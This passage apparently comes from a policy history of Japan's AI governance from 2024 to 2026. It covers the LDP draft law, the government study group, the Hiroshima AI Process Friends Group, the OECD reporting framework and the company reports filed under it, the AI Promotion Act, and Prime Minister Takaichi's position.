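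Under the draft, the government would have set the duties, and industry would have worked out the details, such as how often to run red-team tests and how strong cybersecurity had to be. Developers would have reported regularly to the government or to Japan AISI on what they had done. The government would have been able to publish the reports, give guidance and issue orders. A developer that failed to report or disobeyed an order could have faced a fine or criminal penalties. Unlike the EU's AI Act, the draft did not ban any uses of AI.

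The volunteers had not decided how to measure scale, whether the government would designate models or wait for developers to notify it, or how far the law would apply abroad. Its reach abroad mattered a great deal because foreign companies supply much of the generative AI used in Japan. A law covering only domestic developers would have burdened them and missed most of the models it was meant to cover.

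The Liberal Democratic Party took a milder official position in its *AI White Paper 2024*, published on 11 April. The paper drew on the volunteers' draft but proposed only the "minimum necessary legal framework" for models with extremely high risks. Companies would continue to manage most risks themselves under the business guidelines. The party said it wanted to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". In May a paper from the government's AI strategy team also recommended new rules for large foundation models, according to Hiroki Habuka's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS.

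### Why some wanted a law

The government set up an AI study group of 14 experts to consider whether Japan needed legislation. Yutaka Matsuo chaired it, and his deputy was Murakami, who had publicly argued for guidelines four months earlier. The group first met on 2 August 2024, in a joint session with the AI Strategy Council. The Cabinet Office of Japan's *AI戦略会議（第11回）・AI制度研究会（第1回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024) reports the members' remarks without names and is the best record of what people found lacking in soft law.

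One member had explained the business guidelines to foreign companies, which moved on to other subjects when they heard there were no penalties. The member did not want heavy regulation and said that the major companies complied with soft law anyway, but thought that Japan might need legal force to get information from developers. The member also worried that conscientious companies would do a lot of work for no benefit, and suggested rewarding them with certification or subsidies.

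Some members also wanted a small legal foundation in place before a serious incident, because it would be too late to start drafting one afterwards. Others pointed to harms that had already occurred. One cited the arrest that May of a young person without an IT background on suspicion of using generative AI to make ransomware, software that locks a victim's files for money. Another had often heard of companies using AI to sort student job applicants, and doubted that the systems were fair or that anyone had shown their predictions to be right.

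There were also political reasons. Sanae Takaichi, then the minister for science and technology policy, told the meeting that most people in surveys wanted some regulation of AI. In one survey, later cited in the AI Strategic Council's *Interim Report (Tentative)* (2024), 77% of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulation and only 13% thought they could use it safely under current rules. Japan Up Close's *What Potential New Regulations Mean for Japan’s AI Strategy* (2024) also mentioned complaints about copyright and a fear of falling out of step with the rest of the G7. Europe had passed its AI Act, Canada had a bill before parliament and Britain was planning one, which left Japan in the awkward position of having led the Hiroshima process while having the least AI law of its own.

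The opponents' main argument was economic. One member said developers would have no reason to work in Japan if its rules were stricter than America's. Members also doubted that every problem involving AI needed an AI law. People can write disinformation without AI, for example, and existing law on personal data or the use of a person's likeness might already cover some voice scams. Certification also has a practical problem, because a certificate may be out of date within months.

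Several members wanted something in between. One proposed that developers report regularly on how they manage risks and promptly on serious incidents, while existing laws and the guidelines covered providers and users. This would have kept the reporting duty from the February draft and dropped most of the rest. The duty was probably the most useful part to keep, because Japan AISI could not demand information and the G7 still had no system for collecting it.

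Kishida closed the meeting by calling it the real start of the debate on whether Japan needed a law, but he did not say whether he thought it did. He set out four principles that both sides could accept: Japan should manage risks while promoting innovation, with the guidelines as the base; its rules should be flexible; they should follow international guidelines and work with other countries' systems; and the government should buy and use AI properly itself. He also said that foreign leaders and heads of AI companies often brought up the Hiroshima process when they met him, and that the world was watching what Japan would do at home.

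### The Friends Group

On 2 May 2024, at an OECD meeting in Paris, Kishida extended the process beyond the G7 by launching the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group with 49 countries and regions. Japan chaired the OECD's annual ministerial meeting that year, which gave him an opportunity to promote the process, much as the G7 had in 2023.

In *Speech by Prime Minister KISHIDA Fumio at the Generative AI Side Event*, Kishida (2024) said generative AI could help with healthcare and climate change in previously unthinkable ways, but warned of a "dark side of AI", giving disinformation as his example. He presented international rules and technology as ways to address it. He promised to set up the Global Partnership on AI's planned Tokyo centre, which opened in July, and to support content verification tools of the kind he had proposed in Kyoto.

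He also said that the principles and the code had "contributed to reducing specific risks" of generative AI. He gave no example, and he probably could not have known this, because six months after the code's publication nobody was collecting information on whether developers followed it.

Kishida described the Friends Group as a voluntary framework for countries "supporting the spirit" of the process, which would work together to implement the principles and the code. Joining does not oblige a country to pass a law, report on its progress or pay anything. The code is addressed to companies, and few of the 49 members had any that built advanced AI systems. Member governments can endorse the texts, encourage companies to follow them and draw on them when writing their own rules.

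Kishida did not name any of the members in his speech, the Associated Press noted in a report carried by Newsday (2024). By August there were 53 members. The wide membership had some value for Japan, because critics could call the process a rich countries' club as long as only the G7 had agreed to it, and several speakers in Kyoto had asked for wider participation. But governments outside the G7 were endorsing texts they had not helped negotiate.

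David Boling, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, described the Hiroshima AI Process in GZERO Media's *Japan confronts the “dark side” of AI* as a rather incremental attempt at global regulation. He said Japan wanted to influence other countries' rules but would "nudge countries, not judge countries". He thought the process would struggle to produce anything beyond "statements of high-level principles with limited value".

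That description is fair to the Friends Group but less fair to the code, which includes guidance for developers to guard their weights against insiders and test whether models can copy themselves. Nudging was also the only method available to Japan, since far fewer than 49 countries would have joined a group that judged their AI policies.

### Spending and other diplomacy

At home, the government put far more public money into hardware than into safety. It had set aside about 3.9 trillion yen for the semiconductor industry over the three fiscal years to March 2024. In April it promised up to 590 billion yen more to Rapidus, a new Japanese maker of advanced chips, bringing the company's total to 920 billion. That month it also promised up to 72.5 billion yen to five companies for AI computing.

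Kishida made a state visit to Washington the same month. His joint statement with President Biden included cooperation between Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, and RIKEN, Japan's largest research institute, on AI for scientific research. The two governments also announced $110 million from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft for AI research at two pairs of American and Japanese universities.

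On 21 May Kishida sent a video message to the AI summit in Seoul, which followed the one at Bletchley. He called the summit's work and the Hiroshima process "complementary" (Kishida, 2024, *AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session Video Message by KISHIDA Fumio*). He reasoned that international discussion of AI safety would encourage developers to put the code into practice.

Italy took over the G7 presidency in 2024 and continued the process. At the June summit in Apulia, the leaders said they looked forward to a system for companies to report on how they follow the code, and planned a brand to identify the companies that take part.

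In March, Japan co-sponsored the UN General Assembly's first resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July it co-sponsored another on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. The first had 123 co-sponsors and the second 145, according to *AI Diplomacy*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China and the G7 countries backed both. In September Japan also joined the consensus on the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement that includes commitments on AI governance.

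Japan dealt with military AI separately from the Hiroshima process. It endorsed the American political declaration on responsible military use of AI in 2023. It also endorsed the declarations from the two international REAIM summits on the subject, held in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in September 2024. In July 2024 the Defence Ministry published its first basic policy on AI, which lists seven uses, from detecting targets to office work, and treats AI as a support for human judgement.

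### Kishida leaves office

On 14 August 2024, twelve days after the study group's first meeting, Kishida announced that he would not run for re-election as party leader. Shigeru Ishiba succeeded him as prime minister on 1 October.

The study group had planned an interim report for the autumn. Its members discussed a draft with Ishiba on 26 December. In the final version, published in February 2025, they rejected regulating only the largest models. Habuka attributed the change partly to Donald Trump's return to power and to the Liberal Democratic Party's loss of its majority in the October election, which made ambitious legislation difficult. The AI Promotion Act that parliament passed in 2025 contains no penalties.

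The G7's reporting system was also unfinished. When Kishida left office, the code was eleven months old and no company had yet published a report under it.

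## Company reports and the process after Kishida, 2024 to 2026

When the G7 governments published the code, they promised tools for monitoring it, and work on these was well under way by the time Kishida left office. On 15 March 2024, in a declaration at Trento, Italy, the G7's digital ministers committed to developing the tools with the OECD. The result was a questionnaire called the Reporting Framework.

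Seventeen organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, helped shape the reporting framework for the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), according to Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) in *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*. The OECD tested a draft between 9 July and 6 September 2024 with 20 organisations from ten countries, five of them outside the G7. The participants included developers of advanced AI, universities and firms that audit AI, as the Italian presidency noted in *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD opened the finished framework on 7 February 2025, just before an AI summit in Paris.

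The first version had 39 questions in seven sections, which covered all eleven actions in the code. Eight questions were on identifying risks, eight on risk management and security, five on transparency, eight on governance and incidents, two on marking AI-generated content, four on safety research and four on the benefits of AI.

An organisation may report if it develops or deploys advanced AI systems and is based in a member country of the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or in a country that adheres to the OECD's AI recommendation. Organisations report under a code of conduct that the G7 wrote for developers of the most advanced systems, but the OECD defines "advanced" so broadly that almost any AI system qualifies. A preparatory school in South Korea, for example, has reported twice.

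The OECD publishes the reports in full, but nobody verifies them. Its staff check that each reporting organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Organisations that commit to the code and submit a report appear under an official brand, which the OECD says is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance. The OECD may delist an organisation whose conduct contradicts its report, but it does not investigate, so somebody else would probably have to discover the contradiction.

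### The first round

Published counts of the first reports differ because organisations kept submitting them. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by an American advocacy group, says 17 organisations had reported by 22 April 2025. The total was 19 by the end of that month and 20 after the Canadian company TELUS Digital reported on 28 May. Four more organisations had reported by late November, and the Indian company Infosys became the 25th on 29 December.

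*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution study, covers the 24 reports available in November. Nine of the reporting organisations were Japanese, seven American, two Canadian and two German, and there was one each from Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea. No organisation from the other three G7 countries, Britain, France and Italy, had reported. Eighteen of the organisations had at least 250 employees, three were medium-sized and three had fewer than ten employees.

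The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Microsoft's was the longest, while Anthropic's had 10 pages and the Korean school's had 14. Length is a poor guide to substance. For example, TELUS Digital submitted 43 pages but marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

A larger obstacle to comparison was that organisations described different things. Thirteen wrote about company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Someone choosing between two suppliers might find that one described its general testing policy and the other described how it tested a specific product.

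### What researchers learned from the reports

The Tokyo study by Ema and colleagues is the best source on why companies took part. In April and May 2025, the researchers interviewed people from 11 of the first 19 organisations, seven of them Japanese and four American. They spent 30 to 45 minutes with each company and usually spoke to the people who had drafted its answers. One of the researchers, Fumiko Kudo, had asked Kishida for international rules at his office two years earlier.

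Some interviewees wanted to show international bodies or regulators that they were responsible. Others wrote for the general public or for business customers, who might use the report when choosing a supplier. Many found that collecting the answers made their departments talk to each other. But interviewees complained that some questions were unclear and that they did not know how much detail to give. The sample included nobody who had decided against reporting, so we cannot learn from it why other companies did not report.

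In September 2025 the OECD published its own study of 20 reports, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, by Perset and Fialho Esposito. According to the summary in the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, organisations building highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, and larger technology firms had more advanced evaluation methods. The summary calls the reporting "a quiet but significant revolution in AI governance". That description is too generous, because the OECD runs the framework and relied on companies' descriptions of themselves.

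Bogen and colleagues were more critical, finding most answers high-level and difficult to verify, with few figures such as error rates or benchmark results. Most organisations also failed to separate what they already did from what they were planning or trying out, so a reader could mistake a planned safeguard for one already in use.

Figures in the company reports can show how much effort a company made without showing how safe its model is. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), for example, OpenAI wrote that more than 100 outside testers, speaking 45 languages, had examined its GPT-4o model before release. This is more specific than most answers, but to judge the model's safety, a reader would also need to know what the testers found and how much of it OpenAI fixed. OpenAI referred readers to a separate document for that information.

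The questionnaire was partly to blame, because many of its questions had the form "Does your organization do X?" For example, the OECD asked only for a yes or no on whether organisations use incident reports to identify risks, and OpenAI answered "yes".

Bogen and colleagues also received 110 survey responses. Researchers were the largest group among respondents who gave an affiliation. About half of all respondents knew of the framework but not in detail. The sample was not random, and people interested in AI governance were probably more likely to respond, so awareness is likely to be lower among other people.

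Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that had helped to design the framework took part in the first round of reporting. Bogen and colleagues suggested that governments could take good reports into account when they buy AI or fund projects, which would give companies a practical reason to report.

### The argument over ranking

Ema and colleagues presented a sample ranking of the reports at a meeting in Tokyo on 3 June 2025. Some participants objected strongly because, according to the OECD's summary, ranking "could penalise honesty and deter participation". A crude score might favour a company that writes only that it takes safety seriously over one that admits its safeguards failed.

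This is a fair objection to a single score. It also suits companies with weak practices, and Bogen and colleagues noted that some may resist comparison because it would expose gaps. Without comparison, a company that spends heavily on safety gains little from saying so. A comparison limited to specific facts, such as whether outsiders tested a model before release, would avoid much of the problem, because a company would gain nothing by being vague.

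### Following one action through: marking AI-generated content

Action 7 of the code, on marking AI-generated content, became two questions in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*. The OECD asked what mechanisms, "if any", tell users they are dealing with an AI system, and whether the organisation uses labels, watermarks or similar tools to identify AI-generated content. The code recommends marking content, but a company could submit a complete report saying that it did not.

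OpenAI wrote in the first section of its April 2025 report, in a passage on elections, that it had "implemented C2PA's digital credentials" to make AI-generated content more transparent. C2PA is an open standard for attaching information about a file's origin to the file itself. OpenAI also said that it contributed to the standard.

OpenAI publicly claimed to use a specific, recognised method, and readers can hold the company to that claim. The statement does not show which products carried the credentials, how often the credentials survived editing or sharing, or whether anyone looked at them. It also cannot show that the code caused OpenAI to act, since the company had other reasons to adopt the standard.

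Later evidence came from outside the framework. In a 31 July 2026 update to *Advancing content provenance*, OpenAI announced that it was expanding the work "beyond images" and adding an inaudible watermark to supported audio. Its public verification tool would now accept audio as well as images. Anyone can test a file with the tool, which makes it more useful than the report in that respect, but OpenAI warns that such signals do not guarantee that content is accurate or unedited.

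In the 20 reports the OECD studied, most organisations told users about AI through their policies and product design. Larger firms were piloting watermarks and similar tools, but adoption remained limited. OpenAI was probably ahead of most of the other organisations.

### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a revised questionnaire in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. It wanted to make reporting easier, particularly for small and medium-sized companies, and to make the answers easier to compare.

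The OECD's *HIROSHIMA AI PROCESS VOLUNTARY REPORTING FRAMEWORK V2.0* now has separate tracks for model developers, application developers and deployers (the organisations that put AI systems into use). Each question is marked with the roles that should answer it. The question about security during testing, for example, is for the two kinds of developer. Many questions now combine tick boxes with space for an explanation. An organisation can tick independent red-teaming, for instance, and then state whether a government AI safety institute took part.

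The OECD also added questions about AI agents, which can carry out a task in several steps and use other software. Its staff could then count the answers, which had been difficult with the first version. Of the 31 organisations that reported between June and September 2026, 26 build or deploy agents, according to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*. Twenty of these reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, but only eight described assessments of the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach. An agent with access to a company's payment system can do more damage than the same model without it, so testing the model alone may miss the main danger.

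Tick-box answers have their own weakness, which is clearest in the copyright section. One "safeguard" an organisation can tick is AI training that "comprises a non-consumptive use of any underlying data". This is a legal argument for copying works, similar to the reasoning behind Japan's copyright exception, Article 30-4. A developer can tick the box without having done anything to protect the people who wrote those works.

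Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) welcomed the new structure in *Unmitigated?* but found that the OECD still does not ask organisations which risks they face or which safeguard addresses which risk. A bank could tick the boxes for red-teaming and impact assessments without revealing whether it was worried about fraud or discrimination, or had tested for either. Version 2.0 invites examples of situations in which a system could pose "unreasonable or intolerable risk", but does not require them.

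Their own research suggests that companies will not volunteer this information. They examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies, including Hiroshima reports where these existed. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% did not acknowledge any AI risk. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. The sample left out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not listed companies, so the figures do not describe the whole industry. They are still a good reason to ask about each risk directly.

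### Who reported in 2026

More than 50 organisations had pledged to use version 2.0 by its launch, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The OECD's (2026) list did not include Anthropic, Meta or xAI, although Anthropic still submitted a report.

By 30 November the OECD had published 35 reports under the new version. It released 31 of them on 2 October, including those of Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and, apparently, Google. The other four appeared in November, from Odysai in France, Cognisant in Japan, SUHUL in the United States and By My Side Labs in South Korea, none of which is a leading developer of large models. The OECD had asked for reports by 1 September for its next analysis, but later moved the cut-off to 15 January 2027.

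Fewer than half of the organisations that had pledged to report were on the list by then. Amazon and Mistral AI were among those missing. Neither Meta, which had helped to design the framework, nor xAI had reported in either year. Nine of the 25 organisations from the first round, including Amazon and SoftBank, had not reported again, although the OECD's rules require a report at least every 12 months.

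Ten of the 35 reports came from France, which chaired the G7 in 2026 and had supplied none the year before. Japan, where the process began, had been the largest contributor to the first round. Governments therefore seem able to recruit companies at home when they try. But several of the new French participants, such as the Paris transport operator RATP, mainly use AI or build applications with it. Their reports may help their customers, but contain little about the powerful models that the G7 had in mind in 2023.

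### Japan's AI law

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, under Kishida's successor, Shigeru Ishiba. The Act mainly encourages AI research and use. It created a headquarters of ministers under the prime minister and required the government to write a national AI plan. The government must also issue guidelines in line with international norms, so the Hiroshima principles can indirectly influence Japanese policy.

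The Act places a general duty on businesses to cooperate with the government's AI policies. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and then give the companies involved guidance or advice. A company that ignores the advice faces no fine under the Act, although other laws, such as those on personal data, still apply.

The Act does not require developers to test their models, protect their weights, or publish a Hiroshima report. It omits the main duties in the volunteers' draft law of February 2024, and even the compulsory reporting that one expert proposed as a compromise that August. The OECD's voluntary questionnaire remained the main way for developers in Japan to describe their safety practices in a standard form.

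### The Friends Group and the question of China

Japan continued to expand the Friends Group after Kishida left office. In February 2025 it added the Partners Community, which began with 16 organisations. By March 2026 the Friends Group had 66 members and the Partners Community had 38, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2026).

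The meeting took place in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March, with the OECD and the World Bank as co-hosts. About half of the Friends Group's members attended, and nine countries, including Japan, sent ministers. The group adopted an action plan of voluntary steps for members to take over the following year to improve AI governance and put AI to use. The World Bank announced an AI academy to train people in the Global South and elsewhere. Many members have no companies to which the code would apply, so the academy may matter more to them.

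Masaaki Taira, who led the governing party's AI project team in 2024 before becoming Ishiba's digital minister, has argued that international rules must include China. The Hiroshima process is poorly suited to this. China does not belong to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI and does not adhere to the OECD's recommendation, so a developer based there, such as DeepSeek, could not submit a report.

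Including China would have drawbacks. The G7 agreed on the code in less than six months partly because its members had similar political systems. Under the code, developers should also consider threats to democratic values, and a text that China could accept would probably include less about these threats. But weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves are dangerous wherever the developer is based, and rules on these alone might be easier to agree on, so Taira's argument seems right on this point.

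### Takaichi's position

Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister in October 2025, had been involved in AI governance longer than Kishida. As internal affairs minister in 2016, she proposed the G7 discussion of AI principles that preceded the Hiroshima process. In a March 2026 message to the Friends Group, she called AI a cornerstone of Japan's growth strategy (Takaichi 2026, *The Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process*). She wanted an "interoperable ecosystem" that would minimise risks, but the only specific risks she named were to information security.

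Takaichi was more worried by 9 November, when she joined an online session of a meeting on AI security hosted by the French government and warned of the use of AI in cyberattacks and of loss of control. She said these dangers crossed borders and made international cooperation essential, according to Jiji Press in *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026). She said Japan wanted to host an AI summit soon.

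Takaichi did not sign the meeting's closing document, according to *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (Ziegler, 2026), an article on a German site for news about Japan. Still, her warning covered loss of control, which was not among the topics the G7 leaders had asked their ministers to discuss in May 2023.
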